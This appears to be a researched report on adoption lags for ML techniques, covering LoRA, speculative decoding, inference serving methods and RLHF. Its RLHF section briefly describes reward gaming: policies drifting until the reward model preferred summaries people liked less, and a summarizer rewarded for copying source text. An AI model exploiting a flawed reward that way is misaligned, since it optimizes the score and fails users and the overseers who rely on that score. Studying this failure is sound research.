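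Risk seems to matter more for how widely a technique spreads. PyTorch could offer FlashAttention to all its users because they had little to lose by accepting it. Each team has to decide for itself whether to use Muon, and even small teams run their own trials. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), for example, reports that the developers of a Portuguese model compared Muon with AdamW on about 25 billion tokens before adopting it. In September 2025, Wen and colleagues named only Kimi K2 as a notable exception to the continued use of AdamW. They overlooked GLM-4.5, which also used Muon, but even with two such models Muon was far from standard practice.

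## LoRA: from a 2021 paper to the usual way of adapting open models

Trying LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes only a finished model and some examples, whereas trying Muon takes at least a small pretraining run. LoRA's inventors released code with their paper in June 2021, and Microsoft documented its use in a product nine months later. Outside Microsoft, LoRA took almost two years to become the usual way of adapting a language model.

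### Two thin matrices

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank. The constant α sets the strength of the change. At rank 16, A and B together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million in W.

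However, BA can't be just any matrix. At rank 1, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and the second row is twice the first. Rank 16 allows a sum of 16 such matrices. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training, software can add BA to W permanently, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

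Most of the memory saving comes from the optimizer, because frozen weights need neither gradients nor AdamW's running averages. LoRA saves less computation than memory, because it skips computing gradients for the frozen weights but still runs the whole model and passes the error back through it. The 4,096-by-4,096 example needs 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning, according to a formula in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

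### The results on GPT-3

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) compared several adaptation methods on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The tasks were turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and summarizing chats (SAMSum).

| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | WikiSQL, accuracy | MNLI, accuracy | SAMSum, overlap with human summaries |
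|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Added adapter layers | 40.1 | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA, smaller | 4.7 | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA, larger | 37.7 | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

WikiSQL scores varied by about half a point between runs, so LoRA and full fine-tuning tied on that task. LoRA led on the other two tasks by more than the usual variation. The smaller LoRA version trained only 0.003% of the model's parameters, using rank 1 for the query and value matrices in all 96 layers.

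Training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about the size of the frozen weights at two bytes per weight, and training ran 25% faster. At rank 4, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

Hu and colleagues acknowledged that once software merges an adapter (a trained pair of matrices for each adapted layer) into W, it can't process requests for different adapters in the same batch. Later serving software keeps the adapters separate from W, so one copy of the model can serve many customers at once. Thinking Machines Lab cites Punica, a 2023 system, for this approach and says the inference engines vLLM and SGLang now offer it.

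### Did Microsoft use LoRA before publishing it?

LoRA grew out of an attempt to put GPT-3 into Microsoft's products. Hu recalled in an interview with Sinha in *Perspectives in AI* that full fine-tuning needed at least 96 NVIDIA V100 GPUs and that switching between customized versions took about a minute. His team first tried two other methods. Adapter layers slowed the model down, and prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors placed ahead of the text, gave worse results. LoRA reduced the number of GPUs needed to 24.

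In late May 2021, about three weeks before the LoRA paper, Microsoft announced a feature that used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to write formulas for business apps (*Introducing Power Apps Ideas*). It was one of the company's first product features powered by GPT-3, according to Microsoft's *From conversation to code*. The announcement did not name the fine-tuning method, but on 3 March 2022 Microsoft disclosed in *Behind the Scenes* that the feature used LoRA, which cut the number of GPUs needed for training from 64 to 16.

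The documented lag is therefore nine months, but the product may have used LoRA before the paper was published. Microsoft was fine-tuning GPT-3 for it at about the time Hu's team was looking for a cheaper way to fine-tune. But Hu gave no date for the first production use, and the engineers may have switched to LoRA later, as they switched from GPT-3 to OpenAI's programming model Codex. The lag is minus one month if counted from the April 2022 conference where Hu and colleagues presented the paper.

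### Waiting for models worth adapting

Few people outside Microsoft had much use for LoRA in 2021, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights and most open models were small enough to fine-tune in full. Training GPT-3 took about 7 bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, a 125-million-parameter model needs less than 1 GB.

One exception was the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, available from mid-2021, which would need about 41 GB of memory, more than a gaming graphics card has. But it was much weaker than GPT-3, so there was probably little demand for customized versions.

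Demand first came from users of image generators. Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download, came out in August 2022, and people wanted versions of it for particular characters and art styles. By December the programmer Simo Ryu had published code for applying LoRA to it. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* credits him as the first to try this. Ryu explains in his project description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *lora*, that fully fine-tuned models were too large for people to download and use many of them. His LoRA files took up 1 to 6 MB, and training was twice as fast as with DreamBooth, a popular method at the time. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, had added LoRA to its image library by 29 January 2023.

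Language models followed within weeks. Hugging Face's PEFT, a free library of fine-tuning methods that train few parameters, offered LoRA in February 2023, according to a note in Microsoft's code repository reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. Meta released LLaMA the same month. In March a volunteer project called Alpaca-LoRA trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions in a few hours on one gaming GPU. That spring Hugging Face added LLaMA support to PEFT and made it possible to use several adapters with one base model. Sharing the base model saves a lot of memory in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can otherwise require four separate models.

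Even with LoRA, the frozen weights have to fit in memory. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 GB at two bytes each. In May 2023, *QLoRA* (Dettmers and Pagnoni, 2023) reduced this to about 33 GB by storing each weight in 4 bits, and trained higher-precision LoRA matrices on top. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so QLoRA uses values suited to the bell-shaped distribution of a network's weights. It also compresses the scale factors that 4-bit storage needs. The 65-billion-parameter model could then be fine-tuned on a single 48 GB GPU, and it performed as well as with 16-bit fine-tuning.

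Dettmers and Pagnoni's best QLoRA model, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark after 24 hours of training on one GPU. The benchmark has only 80 questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers, so the result doesn't show that the two models were equally good. Better evidence for QLoRA is that they used it to fine-tune more than 1,000 models, including many that were too large for them to fine-tune in the ordinary way.

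LoRA reached image-model users 18 months after the paper and LLaMA users after about 21 months. These dates were only about four months after the release of the image model that people wanted to adapt, and a few weeks after the release of LLaMA. The long wait therefore reflects a shortage of suitable models more than any difficulty with LoRA.

### Adapters in commercial products

| Event | Date | Months after the paper |
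|---|---|---|
| Microsoft discloses LoRA in Power Apps | March 2022 | 9 |
| LoRA code for Stable Diffusion | December 2022 | 18 |
| LoRA in the PEFT library | February 2023 | 20 |
| QLoRA | May 2023 | 23 |
| Microsoft confirms LoRA in its Azure OpenAI service | May 2024 | 35 |
| Microsoft announces LoRA for a model on Windows PCs | May 2025 | 47 |

The later dates in the table are dates of disclosure, and the products may have used LoRA earlier. The 2024 confirmation comes from Yan's *What fine tune method is used under the fine-tune API for gpt-3.5* (2024), in which a Microsoft moderator replied to a customer's question. By 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* stated that the company uses LoRA. Its fine-tuning service covers closed models such as GPT-4.1 as well as open-weight ones such as Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-20b. Companies can therefore also use LoRA to sell customized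 versions of a closed model without giving customers its weights.

Small adapters also suit devices with little memory, because several features can share one model. Apple described this design for its on-device model in June 2024. The device loads adapters of tens of megabytes as needed. Microsoft (2025) offers LoRA for Phi Silica, a small language model built into its Copilot+ PCs.

How quickly LoRA became standard practice is hard to measure because it changes finished models, so it doesn't appear in lists of new designs like the 53-model table. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call adapting an open model "now the dominant way language models reach production". They work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers, and give no figures to support the claim. The tools and services make it fairly clear that LoRA is a standard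 option, but they don't show what share of fine-tuned models use it.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Many early comparisons were unfair to LoRA because the learning rate, or step size, was too low. The best rate for LoRA is typically about ten times that for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, the guide to a commercial training service, warns that people often keep the full fine-tuning rate and conclude that LoRA works poorly.

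*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) measured this effect on a test of classifying prompts by safety. At the initial learning rates, LoRA scored about 82.6% and full fine-tuning 84.6%. With a separate rate chosen for each method, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, making them statistically equivalent within a margin of one point.

John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on example answers for instruction following and reasoning, at ranks from 1 to 512. They tuned the learning rate for every condition. High-rank LoRA learned almost exactly as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept up at first, then fell behind as the adapters ran out of capacity.

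As a rough rule, Thinking Machines Lab recommends at least as many LoRA parameters as there are tokens in the example answers. LoRA at rank 32 adds nearly 90 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That is enough for many post-training datasets but far from enough for the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

LoRA's performance also depends on which layers are adapted and on batch size. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, and many users copied them. Schulman's team found that adapting only the feed-forward layers worked much better, even with about the same number of trained parameters. In some tests, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

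In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Schulman's team attributes this to how little information the training provides. An answer may be thousands of tokens long, but the model learns only whether it was right, which is about one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 matrices for an 8-billion-parameter Llama have about 3 million parameters.

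Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reproduced the rank-1 result on a 3-billion-parameter model. *SRPO* (2026) used rank 128 with a different training method and reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. The gap is less than one of the contest's 30 problems. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a test of reinforcement learning from human feedback on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning.

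The evidence for exact parity is weaker when models learn from example answers. O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine models and four customer datasets. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the methods were equal. But the gap was small. LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3% to 13% of the parameters, a far larger share than in the GPT-3 tests. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, adapting every expert at rank 64 meant training 2.6 billion parameters.

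### Different changes to the weights

Hu and colleagues based LoRA on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only low-rank changes to a model's weights. But O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which full fine-tuning produced changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than that of typical adapters. Thinking Machines Lab now considers the low rank fairly unimportant, and thinks LoRA works because most post-training involves so little information that a small set of parameters can hold it. As with SwiGLU, developers adopted LoRA before anyone had a settled explanation for why it works.

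LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change the weights differently even when they produce similar scores. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) used the singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in each weight matrix before and after training. LoRA added "intruder dimensions", the researchers' term for strong directions unlike any in the original matrix. Full fine-tuning did not add them, and they were also absent from a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics with LoRA at the very high rank of 2,048.

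In a later version of the paper, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) weakened the intruder dimensions in fine-tuned models. The models became better at predicting text like that used in pretraining and lost very little of their skill at the new task, which is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting. LoRA models still forget less than fully fine-tuned ones after a single round of training, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA keeps a model closer to its pretrained knowledge. But intruder dimensions accumulate when a developer trains a model on one task after another, and LoRA models tend to do worse then.

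Researchers are still working out which LoRA settings suit which kind of training. In November 2026, *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* compared how LoRA's matrices change under the two training methods, to choose better optimizer settings for each. It also cites a trial of Muon with LoRA, in which the update spread more evenly across the available directions.

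## Faster answers: speculative decoding and other inference methods

LoRA makes it cheaper to adapt a model, which a developer does once per task, but running the model costs money with every answer. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a request to a language model can cost ten times as much as an ordinary keyword search. Several methods reduce this cost, or the time users wait, without changing the model's answers.

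### Why one token at a time leaves a chip idle

To produce a token, a chip has to read all the weights that the token passes through. In an example on Mohak Chugh's blog, a dense 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, and an NVIDIA H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so reading the weights takes about 40 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, which the H100 could finish in 0.14 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. A real service would split this model across at least two chips, but that shortens both times about equally.

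Computing several tokens at once would use the idle units, but each token in an answer depends on the ones before it. The chip can instead process many users' requests together, reading the weights once for all of them, or software can guess the next few tokens of one answer and have the model check them in a single pass. Both methods use the same spare capacity, so guessing helps less when a server is already handling many requests.

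### Drafting and checking

In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes g tokens, one at a time. The large model then processes them all in one pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position. Software goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

Here p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the draft model's. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts all g draft tokens, it samples one extra token from the large model's probabilities. Each pass yields between 1 and g + 1 tokens.

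*Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) gives the example of a text that begins "The most well known movie director is". Suppose the large model gives "Steven" 70% and "Quentin" 30%, while the draft model gives them 90% and 10%. The draft model proposes "Steven" 90% of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.7/0.9, so "Steven" comes out 70% of the time. The draft model proposes "Quentin" the other 10% of the time, and the software always accepts it. In the remaining 20% of cases, the software rejects "Steven" and replaces it with "Quentin", the only alternative, which brings "Quentin" to 30% and matches the large model's probabilities exactly.

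With any pair of models, speculative decoding produces each token with the probability the target model gives it. If that probability is p and the draft model's is q, accepted drafts produce the token with probability min(p, q), and replacements add the missing p − min(p, q). A bad draft model makes the process slower but doesn't change the distribution of answers.

If the software accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, the average yield is

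Tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

In the example, a is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. With four drafted tokens, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average. Even an endless draft would average only 5, because all tokens drafted after a rejected one are discarded.

The speedup is smaller than the yield because drafting takes time. If one run of the draft model takes a fraction c of the large model's time, the speedup is the yield divided by 1 + gc. With c at 0.05, the speedup is 2.8. The large model also processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, which is about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token. This extra work takes almost no time if the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

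### From blockwise decoding to draft models

Drafting and checking go back to November 2018, when *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models* (Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit, 2018) introduced extra output layers that predicted several future tokens at once. With the original model frozen and the new layers trained on the ordinary data, the translation system averaged at most 1.76 tokens per pass. Retraining the whole model on another model's translations raised this to 4.95 but lowered the BLEU score by 0.8 points.

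They released their code, but the method needed extra training, and its exact version worked only for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random instead, according to their probabilities.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) removed both drawbacks four years later. Its acceptance rule works with random sampling, and an existing smaller model can write the drafts. Using a 77-million-parameter model to draft for the 11-billion-parameter T5 made translation 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast and summarization 2.3 to 3.1 times as fast. In greedy translation, a draft model with 800 million parameters had more of its tokens accepted (82%, compared with 75% for the small one), but it was so slow that the speedup fell from 3.4 times to 1.7 times.

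DeepMind researchers developed the same idea independently and published it in February 2023, three months after Leviathan's team, in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023). They trained a 4-billion-parameter draft model for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and gave it only eight layers, to reduce communication between chips. With the draft model, Chinchilla generated summaries 1.9 times as fast and computer code 2.5 times as fast, with about the same benchmark scores. The speedup was probably larger for code because code has many predictable phrases. Both teams tested speed on one request at a time.

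Chen and colleagues also considered building the drafting into the large model from the start, or feeding the large model's internal activations to the draft model. They judged both less practical at large scale, but both later became common. EAGLE, published in January 2024, uses the activations, so its draft model can have as little as one layer. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports that EAGLE made the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna 2.1 to 2.8 times as fast on three tasks, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 times for a separate draft model.

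With multi-token prediction, developers build drafting into the model by training an extra prediction module alongside it, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured speedups of 1.3 to 1.8 with Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air on a set of hard science questions. The model's public weights include a module for only the first drafted token. Reusing that module for later tokens lowered acceptance from 92% at the first position to 38% at the third.

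### Use in products

Google disclosed its use of speculative decoding in December 2024, 25 months after the first paper. Leviathan and colleagues wrote that several Google products used it, including AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search. They did not say when Google began using it. They worked at Google, so the company could have started using the method before the paper came out.

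Users of open models had speculative decoding by October 2024, when vLLM (2024), the project behind a popular free inference engine, described three ways of drafting. One used a separate model, another used extra layers, and the third, prompt lookup, copies phrases from the prompt and needs no draft model. New versions then spread faster. EAGLE-3 came out in March 2025, and Marques, Flynn and Kurtz (2025) announced vLLM support for it that July in *Fly Eagle(3) fly*. Google's cloud service Vertex AI offered it by December, according to LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025).

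In August 2025, Meta's *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) called speculative decoding a standard method and described how Meta used EAGLE in production. Speculative decoding therefore probably became standard practice in under three years, though most closed services do not disclose how they run their models. Google made a rare disclosure in May 2026, when *A New Era of Discovery* (Matias, 2026) credited the speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash to newer forms of speculative decoding, including tree-structured drafting, which tries several continuations at once. That month Google also supplied ready-made draft models for its open Gemma 4 models (AI Beat, 2026).

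Speculative decoding is supposed to leave answers unchanged, apart from the effects of rounding. Liu and colleagues found that answers sometimes differed with and without it, even under greedy decoding. But answers also differed when only the batch size changed. Without speculation, answers averaged 737 tokens for single requests and 674 in batches of 32. Speculative decoding did not make answers consistently longer or shorter, so the differences probably come from how GPUs round numbers.

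### Smaller speedups on busy servers

A server that handles many requests together has few idle arithmetic units, so every rejected token takes time away from useful work. In the earlier example, speculation needs 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token. If arithmetic were the only bottleneck, the server would produce a third fewer tokens per second than without speculation. With an acceptance rate of 0.5, speculation would need 2.6 times as much arithmetic.

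vLLM's tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on four H100s showed the same pattern. At one request per second, a draft model made chat answers 1.5 times as fast, and prompt lookup made summaries 2.8 times as fast. At high load, the same methods slowed the system by factors of 1.4 and 1.8, respectively.

| Test | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, draft model, chat | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| vLLM, prompt lookup, summaries | 2.8 | 0.6 |
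| Liu and colleagues, EAGLE, school mathematics | 1.73 (batch of 1) | 1.21 (batch of 128) |
| EAGLE results cited by Meta | 1.3 (batch of 2) | 0.7 (batch of 48) |

Values below 1 are slowdowns. The tests differ in models, chips and software, so they do not give a single batch size at which speculation stops helping. *AgentSpec* (2026) found that speculation sped up a code-writing agent by a factor of more than 2.5 for single requests but slowed it down when the maximum batch size exceeded 32. *JS²* (2026) reports that drafting just one token can slow down a sufficiently busy server, and that an A100 can handle larger batches than a gaming GPU before slowing down.

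As batch size grows, wide drafts lose their advantage before narrow ones. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Liu and colleagues compared a chain of three drafted tokens with a tree of 21. The tree sped up single requests by a factor of 1.85, compared with 1.65 for the chain, but by a batch size of 64 it was slower than no speculation. The large model rejected more than 90% of the tree's tokens.

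A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a large speedup, because drafting also takes time. Liu and colleagues measured 81% acceptance for a draft model paired with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and 75% for one paired with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. But each draft step took about 37.5% of the large model's time with Qwen3 and 12.5% with Llama. With three drafted tokens, the formula gives a speedup of about 1.4 times for Qwen3 and 2.0 times for Llama. Prompt lookup drafts tokens with almost no computation, and it beat EAGLE in code editing when the answer repeated much of the prompt, though it is unreliable elsewhere.

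Engineers can limit the losses by drafting less when traffic is heavy. Meta's software chooses the shape of the draft based on batch size, for example a tree for a single request and a chain of three tokens for larger batches. Meta reported speedups of 1.4 to 2.0 times at large batch sizes from this and many other changes to its engine. Long texts also help preserve the speedup, because reading the KV cache keeps memory the bottleneck even in large batches. The early laboratory figures are therefore a fair guide to how much faster a lightly loaded service can answer one user, but they don't reliably predict how much money a busy service saves.

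Batch size depends on traffic, so operators can't set it directly. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) estimates it with Little's law, which multiplies the arrival rate by the time each request takes. If ten requests arrive per second and each takes six seconds, an average of 60 are in progress.

### Continuous batching and PagedAttention

Early batching wasted many slots because each batch ran until its longest answer was finished. For example, a batch of four answers with lengths of 50, 100, 150 and 500 tokens would take 500 steps with four slots each, but only 800 of those 2,000 slots would produce a useful token. Continuous batching updates the batch after every token, so a waiting request can take over a slot as soon as an answer ends. Orca, a research system presented in July 2022, introduced this method for language models. vLLM included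 it at its release in June 2023, according to vLLM's *A high-throughput and memory-efficient inference and serving engine for LLMs*.

Memory then limited batch size. Existing systems kept each request's KV cache in one continuous block of memory, so they reserved room for the longest possible text. Kwon and colleagues calculated that a 13-billion-parameter model could need 1.6 GB to cache one text of 2,048 tokens. On a 40 GB A100, about 12 GB remained for caches, enough for seven such reservations. If texts averaged 400 tokens, the same space could hold caches for about 37 of them. In their tests, existing systems used only 20% to 38% of the cache memory for actual tokens.

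PagedAttention reduces wasted memory in the key-value cache by managing it the way operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks that can be stored anywhere in memory and uses a table to track each request's blocks. A request gets a new block only when its last one is full, so with blocks of 16 tokens, each request leaves space for at most 15 tokens unused. vLLM, which Kwon and colleagues built around this method, served two to four times as many requests as earlier systems at the same latency.

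PagedAttention, part of the vLLM inference engine, was in use before it was published. Kwon, Li and colleagues report in *vLLM*, the June 2023 launch post, that Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, had used the engine since mid-April and that it halved the number of GPUs needed for that traffic. The paper followed in September. Chatbot Arena used vLLM to serve open models such as Vicuna, so this early use reached many people but did not involve a frontier model.

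The method required attention kernels to find keys and values scattered across memory, which could slow them and took extra programming. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found in *vAttention* that paging made FlashAttention-2 up to 37% slower at reading prompts, and that FlashAttention-3 did not support paging at release. Many users evidently considered the larger batches worth these drawbacks, and vLLM's developers had done most of the programming for them.

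### Reusing and separating the work on prompts

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. Prefix caching stores the keys and values for this text and reuses them. The match has to start at the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. Kwon and colleagues described sharing blocks of stored keys and values between requests in September 2023, but vLLM's documentation for version 0.5.0 still listed prefix caching as experimental.

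Developers of closed models passed on part of the saving to customers in 2024. In August, Anthropic began charging 25% more than the normal input price to store tokens in a cache, and a tenth of the normal price each time they were reused. If 100 questions in quick succession share 10,000 tokens of instructions, the cost of those instructions falls by 89%. OpenAI introduced a 50% discount on cached tokens in October. These discounts gave customers a reason to put the unchanging part of a prompt first.

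Reading a prompt and writing an answer also put different demands on a chip. The model can process thousands of prompt tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, whereas writing mostly keeps the memory busy. When both jobs share a machine, one user's long prompt can delay the next token of everyone else's answer. *Splitwise* (Microsoft researchers, November 2023) proposed using separate machines for the two jobs. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) developed a similar design that chooses the hardware for each job separately.

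Moonshot AI described Mooncake, the system behind its Kimi chatbot, in July 2024, eight months after *Splitwise*. By August 2025, Meta was using separate machines in production to process prompts and write answers. With this setup, the first machine has to send the prompt's whole KV cache to the second. For the largest Llama 2, the cache for a 32,000-token prompt would be about 10 GB. Operators also have to decide how many machines to give each job, and the best split changes with the traffic.

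This makes separation harder to adopt than the other methods. Hao AI Lab (2025), whose members helped design DistServe, attributes much of the recent change in serving systems to separation. But *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) still describes its large-scale use as limited because it is so complex to set up. In the paper's tests, separation helped most with large models and long prompts. When a team at DaoCloud set up GLM-5.2 on 24 GPUs in July 2026, its first configuration took nearly 40 milliseconds per token, twice the team's limit (vLLM, *From Day 0 to Production SLAs*, 2026).

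### Did low risk make them spread?

| Method | First public description | Documented use | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockwise decoding, the forerunner | November 2018 | Google products (speculative decoding), December 2024 | 73 |
| Speculative decoding | November 2022 | Google products, December 2024 | 25 |
| EAGLE | January 2024 | Meta's Llama service, August 2025 | 19 |
| Continuous batching | July 2022 | vLLM, June 2023 | 11 |
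| PagedAttention | June 2023 | Chatbot Arena, April 2023 | −2 |
| Prefix caching | September 2023 | Anthropic's prices, August 2024 | 11 |
| Separate machines | November 2023 | Kimi, July 2024 | 8 |

An operator can test any of these methods on part of its traffic and compare the costs within days. The answers stay the same apart from rounding, so the operator doesn't have to evaluate the model again, and it can usually go back to the old software. Developers have to choose multi-token prediction before pretraining, but an operator can still leave the extra module unused.

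Methods may spread faster when adopting them carries little risk. That would help explain the slower spread of separate machines, which require new hardware arrangements. It would also help explain the long documented lag of speculative decoding, whose savings are the least certain, although Google's late disclosure may account for much of that lag.

But low risk doesn't fully explain the short lags, because an operator could have switched blockwise decoding off just as easily in 2018. Its restriction to greedy decoding held it back, and a lack of demand probably did too. Before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the paper by Leviathan and colleagues appeared, few companies generated enough text with large models for a threefold speedup to justify much engineering. Most of the later methods arrived just as the total cost of generating text was rising steeply, so their short lags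 reflect sudden demand as well as low risk.

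## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: five years from paper to product

Unlike the inference methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's answers, to bring them closer to what users want. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody can write a program that scores helpfulness, so RLHF learns the score from people's choices. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version in June 2017, the same month as the transformer, and ChatGPT came out 65 months later.

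### From comparisons to a reward

A developer usually starts by fine-tuning a pretrained model on answers written by people. The model then produces several answers to each prompt, and people choose the best one or rank them, because they find it hard to give consistent numerical scores.

A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. If people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss for that comparison is

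Loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between the two answers' scores into a probability. Only this difference matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted chance that a human prefers the first is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31.

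In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the current model, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is about 1.5. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in July 2017.

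Without the penalty, the language model drifts toward answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model's scores for those answers are unreliable. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tested this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by training summarizers with progressively weaker penalties. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

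### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe their contribution as scaling reward learning from human comparisons up to deep networks. They credit the basic approach to work from 2012 and 2014 on much simpler tasks. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. Between 30 minutes and five hours of these comparisons were enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks. About an hour of comparisons was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula.

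Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to text with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. After 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. A model trained to summarize with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied, using whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred its output to the human-written summary for 96% of the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy, which would have rewarded the model for copying rather than for summarizing well.

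A year later, Stiennon and colleagues fixed this largely by managing the labelling better. They sent out comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check, and gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

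*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask of GPT-3. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. These figures measure how well the models do what customers ask, not how much they know. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

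OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced on 27 January 2022 that InstructGPT models were now the default for its paying developers. The deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method", according to a footnote. According to a model list that OpenAI published later, cited in a comment under the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the deployed text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate human-written answers and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. This method uses human feedback but no reinforcement learning, although earlier RLHF models may have written some of the top-rated outputs. Histories often still treat the release as RLHF's first commercial use.

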